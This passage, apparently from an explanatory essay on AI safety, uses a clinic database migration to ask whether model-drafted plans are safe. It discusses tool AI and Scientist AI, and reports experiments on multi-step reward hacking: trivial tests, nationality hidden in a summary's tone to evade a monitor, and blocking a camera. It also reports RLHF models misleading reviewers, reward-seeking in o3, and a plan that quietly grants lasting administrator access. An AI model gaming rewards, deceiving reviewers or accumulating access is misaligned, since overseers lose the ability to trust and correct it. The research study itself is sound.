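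A milder version of the problem affects any choice based on imperfect judgement. Suppose a draft's apparent merit is its true merit plus an error in the manager's judgement, and that true merit and error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apparent merit then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking draft scores about 3.5. Since true merit and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average, and the draft's true merit is about 1.8.

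| Number of drafts | Apparent merit of the best-looking draft | Its true merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

With each extra search, the manager's chosen plan falls further short of its score but is still a better plan. If the errors were three times as variable as the merit, the best-looking of 100 drafts would score about 7.9 and have a merit of only 0.8, which is better than a random draft. Ordinary errors of judgement therefore make search less useful but not dangerous.

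Siren worlds require a different kind of error, in which the flaw makes a draft more attractive. For example, permanent administrator access could appeal to a manager who likes the promise of automatic corrections and doesn't know what else the access allows. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has such a flaw, the flaw is serious, and the flawed draft always looks better than the sound ones. A manager who approves a single random draft has a 0.1% chance of approving a flawed one. If the manager picks the best-looking of 100 drafts, the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 drafts it is 63%.

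Armstrong suggested searching less thoroughly, either by accepting the first option that is good enough or by limiting the options. If a fifth of all drafts seem acceptable, including all the flawed ones, a manager who takes the first acceptable draft has a 0.5% chance of choosing a flawed one. Limiting the plan to twenty-five yes-or-no decisions leaves about 33 million possible futures. Armstrong thought this was probably too few to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions started a process that optimised for approval. Both methods give up some quality, because a wider search also finds more of the best options.

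The manager may not know how many plans the system considered. Some drafting systems generate and score many candidate plans and then show only the best one, as ADAS and AFlow did. This should mostly help if the scores come from tests of whether the plans work. But if they come from predictions of what people will approve, the single draft the manager sees could carry the same risk as the best-looking of 1,000.

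### Drafters with biases but no preferences

Rosenthal (1990) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. To predict an outcome, a modeller has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what.

The first of these, that the drafter has a preferred outcome, is the most doubtful when the drafter is an AI. A consultant who wants access to the database has a preferred level of access and will push the manager as close to it as possible. Drexler argues that a planning model can instead take its goal from the prompt and plan for a different one when the prompt changes, whereas an agent with goals may defend them against change. Unless training gives it aims of its own, such a model has no reason to find out how much access the manager would tolerate.

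It may still favour some plans over others. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. Each had one option that fitted the values AI companies train into their models and another that served a legitimate business aim. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor the contamination. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a financial crisis, strong competitors, and a duty to shareholders.

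With neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option that fitted their training every time in all 20 dilemmas. Park counted a reversal when pressure led a model to choose the other option in most of its answers. GPT-5 mini reversed in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%. The effect of training is clearer in a comparison of two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. Among the dilemmas where each version had initially favoured the trained option, the version without the final stages of training reversed in 67% of cases and the finished version in 8.8%.

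Training also changed whose interests Llama ranked first. Park asked both Llama versions to rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The unfinished version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The finished version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

Many people would welcome a lean towards food safety, and none of this suggests that the models wanted anything. The experiment used small models, short questions and general pressure instead of clear instructions. A model that refuses to recommend continued production in a crisis might still leave lasting access out of a migration plan if the manager asked it to. But the manager has to know to ask, and the leanings matter most on points that nobody mentions.

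On the clinic's scale, a bias can have the same result as a preference. If a model tends to draft plans with 3 units of access because this makes later repairs easier, a manager who can't write a plan and for whom not migrating is as bad as granting 4 will accept 3, just as they would from the consultant. The results differ when the model's usual draft contains 6. The consultant would have expected a refusal and offered 4. A model with no stake in the outcome proposes 6, the manager refuses, and the next draft can drop to 0 if the manager says what was wrong.

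A bias is therefore easier to correct than a preference, provided someone notices it. It can also affect far more people, because a widely used model could put the same unnecessary permission into plans for thousands of clinics, while one consultant's preference for access affects that consultant's clients. The clinics' managers would have little reason to find the permission odd if every draft they had seen contained it.

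## Which parts of the safety case depend on who writes the plan

The case for non-agentic AI concerns a capable system that pursues something nobody asked for and resists being stopped. This is a worse problem than a biased draft plan, which an attentive manager can correct. Proponents of non-agentic AI seldom discussed who should write the plan, because they relied mainly on other safeguards. Some of those safeguards work no matter who writes the plan, but others are weaker when a model has chosen the steps.

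### Three versions of the case

Karnofsky's 2012 case for tool AI rests on the claim that a tool wants nothing. It is instructed only to work out the best option and display it, so it has no reason to trick the person reading it. Karnofsky contrasted this with an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, which the Singularity Institute's writers tended to picture as a hostile agent locked in a box. A tool would also treat its data as fixed. If more data would help, it would display that suggestion and let people decide, although Karnofsky thought people could stop reviewing some steps once they had seen them work as intended.

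Drexler's version, Comprehensive AI Services, depends more on how people divide up the work. In engineering design, for instance, one service would turn a client's wishes into a specification, another would generate candidate designs, and others would simulate and score them. None of these services has the task of improving the world in general. A design project also has a budget, a deadline and a finite purpose. Drexler expected people to keep strategic decisions but thought competition would push them to hand over tactical ones, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, where the slower side loses.

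In 2025, Bengio and colleagues emphasized memory more. They argued that having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, and that a system needs a lasting internal state to keep track of that preference. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no such state. It would estimate the probability that an answer is true, start afresh with every query, and always give the same result for the same query.

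LawZero, a nonprofit whose research Bengio directs, has since developed the proposal further. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Bengio summed up the idea as building honesty into AI in order to get safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that would differ from today's language models in two main ways:

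- **The data separate facts from statements.** If someone writes online that a certain database is secure, the training data record only that this person wrote it. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor will then explain the goals and deceptions it finds in human writing instead of imitating them.
- **Training ignores the effects of answers.** Developers never reward or select a version of the Predictor for what its answers bring about. If they later observe such effects, they may add them only as ordinary observations to the data for a future training run.

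The Predictor only returns probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, queries it and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of certain harms. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that it would work at 55% and the chance that releasing this answer would cause harm at 30%, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

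The main mathematical result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training score, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. As an illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

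### Six premises and three ways to plan

Across these texts, the case for non-agentic AI draws on up to six premises:

1. No goal persists from one model call to the next.
2. Each call has limited time and resources.
3. People can inspect the intermediate results.
4. Permissions are narrow.
5. People choose the ends.
6. People choose the steps.

Karnofsky's safety case relied most on inspection, Drexler's on limited tasks and human choice of ends, and Bengio and colleagues' on Scientist AI having no lasting goal. None of these safety cases required people to choose the steps, and Scientist AI would itself suggest which experiments scientists should run.

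Drexler came closest to discussing the question when he separated the human roles of taking part in a process, setting its objectives, and monitoring it for trouble. He argued that people needn't take part when AI systems improve basic AI technology, as long as they set the objectives and monitor the work. But he excluded applications that affect the world directly, such as the clinic's migration, and expected many of them to need extensive human involvement.

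The table shows how each premise fares in the clinic under the three arrangements.

| Premise | Manager writes the plan | Model drafts, manager approves | Model plans and acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting goal | Holds | Holds for each call, unless the model redrafts as results come in | Fails |
| Limited calls | Holds | Holds for each call, but the plan can have lasting effects | Holds only if something outside the agent stops it |
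| Inspection | Holds | Holds, but the model also chose the checks | Mostly possible only afterwards |
| Narrow permissions | Holds if code enforces them | Holds if the draft can't change them | Holds if the agent can't change them |
| People choose the ends | Holds | Holds for the overall end, but the model may add smaller ones | Holds for the overall end, with more room for additions |
| People choose the steps | Holds | Fails, because the manager only consents to them | Fails |

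The premise about lasting goals is easy to misjudge because the plan persists after each model call ends. The call that matches column names has no goal beyond its table, whoever decided that the call should happen. The call that drafts the plan also ends, and the drafting model has no further part in the work. But the plan determines what every later call is for, much as a lasting goal would inside an agent. That direction came from a person if the manager wrote the plan, whereas much of it came from the model if the model drafted the plan, though in a form that the manager could read and change.

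The premise fails completely once the model sees the results of each step and drafts the next ones in response. Bengio and colleagues warned that this loop could turn Scientist AI into an agent.

Short calls limit how long the model works, but not how long the effects of its work last. One short call could give the migration script permanent administrator access. A person could write that step too, so human authorship doesn't remove the weakness, although the manager would at least know about the access. Drexler's limits on time, cost and purpose apply to the whole project. The clinic could do the same by setting an end date for every account and permission the plan creates. That rule would also restrain an autonomous agent.

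When a model drafts the plan, the manager can still inspect any result passed between calls, because ordinary software still does the passing. But the model now chooses which checks the plan includes. The manager's own plan compares record counts because the manager knows that 40,000 appointments minus 300 duplicates should leave 39,700. A model's draft might include that check but none for permissions. A manager who read only the results of the checks would then conclude that everything had gone well, even if the permissions were wrong.

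The premise about permissions depends on who grants them, and that may not be the plan's writer. If an administrator fixes the script's permissions beforehand, the seventh step does nothing, whoever wrote it. But if the software grants whatever permissions an approved plan lists, the plan's writer in effect sets them.

The manager chose the migration under all three arrangements, but nobody asked for the seventh step's additional goal, which is to catch stray records in the weeks afterwards. Drexler's distinction between strategy and tactics is hard to apply to a step like this, because it decides what will control the clinic's records for years even though it looks like a minor detail of a strategy the manager has already settled.

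Only the last premise depends entirely on who writes the plan. A manager is unlikely to write in a step that nobody wanted, but if a model drafts the plan, either the manager has to notice such a step or the permissions have to block it. Without the premise, the design therefore relies more on its other safeguards. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, Drexler or Bengio, since none of them relied on the premise.

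### Whether a suggestion is safer than an action

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* challenged the idea that displaying a plan is simple. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky objected that no useful planner can check every action; even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on what its search finds easily as well as on what the user wanted. It also has to decide how to explain the plan, which requires some standard for a good explanation.

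The obvious standards can all go wrong. A program designed to give accurate predictions can cause the outcome it predicts. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs that death is certain and near, having predicted that this news will lead the person to suicide. The suicide makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program designed to produce good outcomes may instead give users false information because believing it would lead them to do what is scored as good.

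Drexler addresses the worry about manipulation by changing what the planner optimises. Advice produces results only if the client accepts it, so a planner that maximises results will also shape its advice to win acceptance. A planner can instead look for the advice that would work best if the client took it, so that the chance of acceptance doesn't affect the score.

Suppose the six-step draft is worth 10 to the clinic, but the manager is worried about stray records and has only a 60% chance of accepting it. The seven-step draft is worth only 8 because of the lasting access, but its promise of automatic corrections raises the chance of acceptance to 95%. A planner that maximises results offers the seven-step draft, because 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 is more than 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the planner instead assumes acceptance, it compares 10 with 8 and offers the six-step draft.

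This removes the reason to manipulate the manager, provided that developers build planners that way. Drexler warned that competition may push them to do otherwise. If developers measure success by demand, they will favour appealing advice, which is often harmful. His solution also doesn't cover a planner that misunderstands the request, as the one in the disease example did. He accepted that avoiding such plans depends on the quality of the options and of their assessments.

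Yudkowsky also worried about plans that people can't check. A chess program can justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't confirm that the protein would fold as promised, so they would have to approve it on faith. Biologists can now check the planner's claim against a separate AI system's prediction of how the protein folds, but they then rely on that system.

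However, people already act on advice they can't check. A patient who agrees to an operation usually can't assess the surgeon's plan, but we don't normally conclude that the surgeon has taken control of the patient's life. The manager could likewise hire a consultant for the migration without being able to assess the consultant's plan. The clinic's plan is also much easier to check than a protein, because someone who knows databases can look through the permissions and find the ones that never expire.

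The comparison with experts has limits, however. Surgeons hold licences, patients can sue them, and both usually want the patient to recover. A drafting model has no licence or liability, and the two sides disagree partly over whether it shares the manager's aims.

Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when someone "approves a suggestion" from an AI. The gain depends partly on how often approvers detect harmful plans. If they caught harmful plans only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and all the harmful plans were equally bad, approval would prevent at most 13.6% of the harm, whether or not the system is called a tool.

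### Whether the danger lies in the plan

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader argument that the danger comes from powerful plans, whoever carries them out. He rejects the view that advanced AI is dangerous because of something mysterious about agents or self-awareness.

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down. All that people know about it is that it would achieve some superhumanly difficult goal, such as running a software copy of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

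- A goal that difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
- Almost any ambitious plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats.
- People's bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI.

This argument applies even if the model that drafts the plan has no goals and people carry out every step, so neither condition gives any protection. If a thousand obedient workers followed the steps by hand, the result would be the same as if an autonomous agent had followed them.

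Bensinger points out that people wrote most of the impressive plans we know, and that people have largely overlapping values and ways of thinking, so powerful plans in general look safer than they are. Their shared values and ways of thinking also suggest that a person's plan would be less dangerous than a machine's equally ambitious plan, because few people would devise a plan that uses up the resources everyone needs to live. If so, replacing the human author with a model removes an important protection. A person who approves the model's plan restores that protection only if they recognise what is wrong with it.

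The seventh step of the clinic's plan is a mild example of gathering resources. A migration is more likely to leave no stray records if the script keeps access to everything. The step threatens no one's life, and a clinic's database migration is far from superhumanly ambitious.

One reply to Bensinger's argument is that approvers know more than the people in the thought experiment, who know only that the plan works. The manager can read all seven steps and ask what each one is for. This is a good answer for a migration, but it weakens as plans get harder to follow, and the most ambitious plans may be as hard to check as Yudkowsky's protein.

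Another reply is that nobody picks plans at random. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected to a similar picture, in which AI training samples at random from the networks that do well. The commenter pointed out that training favours simple networks, but wasn't sure how much this affected the argument. Models that learn from human writing may also draft plans much like human ones. Bensinger had considered this possibility, but thought a system that imitated people well enough to do superhuman science might still work quite unlike a person.

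Drexler would avoid the problem by dividing such a goal into separate tasks. He discusses a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI has to cure cancer and might steal resources and kidnap people for experiments. Medical research consists of many tasks, including running experiments, allocating money and treating patients, and law and professional rules already require human oversight of several of them. Separate AI systems could do these tasks, while others examined how each proposal would be likely to affect people. A plan that involved kidnapping would have to get past all of these checks.

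This reply is convincing when the tasks are fairly independent, but less so when the difficulty lies in combining them, because a model may also draft the plan for combining them.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of the argument about plans. They warn that asking even Scientist AI for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, even if nothing rewards it for reaching a goal. Choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, a search for plans that reach it may find loopholes. For instance, the clinic might bar staff from keeping administrator access after a project ends. A plan could obey that rule but defeat its purpose by giving the access to a script.

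The Scientist AI proposal uses another copy of Scientist AI to estimate the risk of each output, allowing for every reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. That copy might infer that the clinic's rule was probably meant to cover scripts too. The proposal also argues that the checking system has to be at least as capable as the system it checks. An approver with no experience of database permissions may not meet that standard.

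### Agency in the model and in the whole system

Some of the disagreement arises because people apply the word "agent" to different things. A model that drafts one plan and stops has little agency. It may be very intelligent, but it can only return text, and it keeps no memory of the task afterwards. The clinic as a whole, with its staff, software and plan, has much more agency. It observes its databases, acts on them, records what it has done, and works for days to finish the migration.

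When the manager wrote the plan, the clinic already had that agency, and its direction came from people. When a model drafts the plan, part of that direction comes from the model, though the clinic is no more of an agent than before. In this sense, an approved draft brings back model-directed agency, even though no single model call behaves like an agent.

The best argument for the hybrid is that a model can propose a plan without pursuing it. The plan comes from a bounded service whose task ends once the manager has the draft. An agent that wanted the administrator access would have reason to hide it, argue for it, or try again after a refusal, but a drafting model without aims of its own would not. When the manager deletes the seventh step, nothing in the system works to restore it, and the six remaining steps are no worse for having come from a model.

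This case holds only if the model has no aims. Bengio and colleagues point out that a question-answering system can affect the world through its users, so it may count as an agent that acts indirectly. Even a goal as harmless as long-term accuracy could cause trouble, because the system could become more accurate by making the world more predictable. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose while playing for Brazil. The Predictor's training is designed to rule this out.

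The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor, which LawZero is now studying. Any agency a system needs should come from the scaffold, where people can audit the code.

A model-drafted plan fits poorly into this scheme. Engineers can audit a scaffold once and reuse it, but a drafting model writes a new plan for every task, so each plan needs its own audit. The mathematical argument is also harder to apply, because it concerns harms that usually require many coordinated errors in separate answers, whereas a draft can contain a whole coordinated sequence of steps in one answer. In the clinic's draft, for example, an early step could create an account that looks harmless until the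 seventh step gives it permanent access.

More importantly, the clinic's drafting model would be an ordinary language model, trained first to imitate human writing and then to give answers people approve of. Bengio and colleagues identify both kinds of training as sources of hidden goals, so their safety argument gives no assurance about a plan that such a model drafts.

If LawZero succeeds in building a Predictor, the Predictor could check the draft. For example, it might estimate the chance of a serious data breach within a year at 3% with the seventh step and 1% without it. The odds of a breach would then be about three times as high with the step, and the scaffold could block the step if the clinic had set a limit below that. This would help a manager who knows little about permissions, though someone would still have to decide which harms to ask about.

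How often the model redrafts the plan also affects where the system's direction comes from. If the model drafts the plan once and the manager approves all of it, the model can't adapt its choices to what happens later. It can adapt if it proposes one step at a time and sees each result before proposing the next, with the manager approving each step. If the manager approves 97% of these requests, as users of Claude Code do, and each decision is independent, a seven-step task has about an 81% chance (0.97⁷) of finishing without a refusal. In most runs, then, the system would behave like an autonomous agent that pauses for approval before each step.

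Advocates of non-agentic AI disagreed about how long people would keep these pauses for human decisions. In an earlier conversation, Karnofsky had argued that AI would naturally develop as a tool, because most software makes suggestions to people. Drexler thought that even leaders who kept strategic decisions for themselves could, under time pressure, choose quickly and instinctively from a list of good options. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix without permission, because a person's answer wouldn't be worth the trouble of asking. As model drafts improve, managers may come to think that more of the steps in a migration plan don't need their approval either.

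## How training can give a planner aims of its own

A drafted plan may not show whether the model that wrote it has aims of its own. Suppose two models draft the clinic's migration plan and return the same six steps. The first lists them because administrators usually move databases that way. The second considers adding permanent administrator access but leaves it out because it predicts that a reviewer will object. It might add the access if it expected nobody to check.

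Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a similar case in programming. A model notices that it could cheat by writing code that does nothing except pass the tests. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. Meinke calls this reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high reward and acting on it. It can occur without reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward hacking can also occur without reward-seeking. In one experiment, a program with no concept of reward hacked its reward by learning to steer a boat in circles and hit the same target repeatedly.

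Training a model on its output can also change its reasons for producing that output. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which rewarding a behaviour also strengthens the motivation behind it. If both models earned full marks for the six steps, training would strengthen the first model's habit of following normal practice and the second model's habit of predicting the reviewer.

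### Three training signals

Developers can train a planner to imitate human plans, to write plans that reviewers approve, or to write plans that succeed when someone carries them out. The last two usually involve reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

| Training signal | What the planner learns to favour | When it would add lasting access |
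|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Plans like the human examples, including their mistakes | When the people who wrote the examples often did |
| Approval | Plans that look good to reviewers | When reviewers like the promise of automatic corrections |
| Success | Plans that raise the measured score by any available means | When the access raises the score and the score ignores the risk |

If 5% of the human plans include lasting access, a planner that imitates them perfectly will include it about 5% of the time. The planner can also pick up the interests of the people it imitates. If it is trained on plans by outside consultants, it could learn to leave consultants with access, even though the planner itself has nothing to gain from further work.

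Training on success can take a planner much further from the examples. Suppose a developer runs each draft on a simulated clinic and scores it by the share of records that are correct a month later. If lasting access raises this share from 97% to 99%, training will favour drafts that include it. Nearly every draft could end up including lasting access, even if every reviewer would have refused it.

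Developers often combine these signals. On top of imitation and approval, language models increasingly also learn from tasks that software can score automatically.

### Crediting a step with what follows

Success is harder to reward when a planner works in stages, because an early step may matter only for what it makes possible later. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by crediting the early step for later rewards. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposed withholding that credit.

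In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action *a* in the current situation *s* is the one that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and developers may count distant rewards for less than near ones. MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The planner can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

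Suppose the clinic's planner proposes one step at a time and begins by creating an account for the migration. An ordinary account leads to a final score of 8. An account that can later expand its own permissions leads to 9, because a later step uses it to correct stray records. Neither account earns an immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the second account because of its higher final score. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no need for the extra power might give the ordinary account 8 and the other one 6, so the planner learns to create the ordinary account. The overseer doesn't have to realise that a later step would use the extra permissions.

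Farquhar and colleagues call such a scheme multi-step reward hacking. Earning the reward takes at least two steps. They tested MONA in three settings built to make this kind of hacking possible.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned a lower training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

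In a loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model rewrote each application as a summary that omitted the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing in either model's summaries.

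When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. However, the monitor probably didn't teach the ordinary model to hide the information. When they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality in one run, the model still encoded it in the tone. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

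In a grid world, a program earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. The program could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA program did not. In a further test, a program that had started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so after MONA training.

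The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that gave away the nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. A developer who judged each step of a migration plan by simulating the rest of the migration could bring back the same problem.

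### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

Training with MONA means losing strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled leading players at first and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

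They also show that, in theory, a perfectly trained MONA planner does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's approval reflects how well the expert would do from each new situation, while a perfect imitator only equals the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more reward than either. The experiments don't show how much reward MONA would give up in useful work, because the extra reward that ordinary reinforcement learning earned in all three settings came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think that developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in these systems, and that MONA may become necessary when developers no longer can.

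MONA fits a planner that proposes a step, sees the result and then proposes another, but not one that drafts all seven steps at once. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response it can react to, so by their definition the whole draft is one step. MONA can't separate creating an account near the start of the draft from giving that account a permission near the end, because both belong to the same action.

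A developer could still base the reward for the whole draft on a reviewer's approval instead of the draft's results. This would remove the reward for schemes that work without the reviewer understanding why. But if the reviewer liked the seventh step's promise of automatic corrections and missed the risk, training would still reward that step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent such single-step hacking, and they advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Even with small steps, a planner trained this way could earn more reward by misleading the reviewer.

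### How training for approval can mislead reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings, then reward the first model for high predicted ratings.

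They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on judgements of similar answers and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because pilot reviewers had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Paid reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

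Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table show the detection rate, which here is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers did not accept as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
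| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. One program passed all of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. On the reading questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the evidence they invented was more believable.

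Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. Correctness then improved, and the output misled reviewers much less often. This suggests that much of the problem came from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, not from reinforcement learning alone.

The models were small and are now old, the reviewers had little time, and the programming reward only approximated human approval. Still, the result is worrying for drafted plans because the reviewers were judging finished answers and programs, and the programmers could run the code, while the clinic manager has only a plan to read.

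Similar problems appear in newer work that doesn't use human raters. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four controlled settings, where models learned shortcuts such as overstating how likely their answers were to be correct. In some cases a model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only the score would have missed the shortcut.

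### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

A model can learn to please reviewers without representing them, because convincing answers earned more reward. A reward-seeking model instead adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure this.

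Researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The difference in their behavior shows how strongly the model follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

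Højmark and colleagues gave the leadership the opposite preference because models otherwise tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. They put the preferences in training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

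They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest when it believed that honesty would earn a reward. It would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary test with an honest grader. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the trend was stronger in some sets. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

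These were unfinished versions of o3, and the released model had further training. The effect may also depend on the model or the training method. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that such training won't always produce reward-seeking.

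Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that checks a model in everyday use as a grader, so a reward-seeking planner might treat the clinic manager as one too. It would then resemble the consultant who works out how much access the manager will tolerate. It could also respond to the automatic classifier that checks an agent's actions, or to an imagined reviewer. If it believed nobody was checking, its habit of pleasing graders would no longer keep its plans in line with what people wanted.

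### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to study how a trait spreads during training even though nobody rewards it directly. One tool is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In a simplified version, where training repeats each draft in proportion to its score,

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and score / average score

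The covariance measures how far drafts with the trait tend to score above the others, and it is largest when the trait is neither very rare nor nearly universal. Suppose 10% of a planner's practice drafts grant lasting access, and these score 0.9 on average while the rest score 0.8. The covariance is 0.009 and the average score is 0.81, so their share rises by about 1.1 percentage points, to 11.1%. If the advantage stayed the same, more than half of the drafts would grant lasting access after 19 rounds.

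The access may not cause the higher scores. It could just be more common in thorough drafts, which score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with small language models. The reward depended on the quality of the model's actions, while a separate trait was only correlated with quality. The Price equation closely matched how the trait changed during training. Training couldn't spread a trait that never appeared.

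Some traits help with only one kind of task, while others help with many. Suppose a planner makes 10,000 practice attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task could help in about 1,000 of them if they cover 10 kinds, but in only about 10 if they cover 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts either way.

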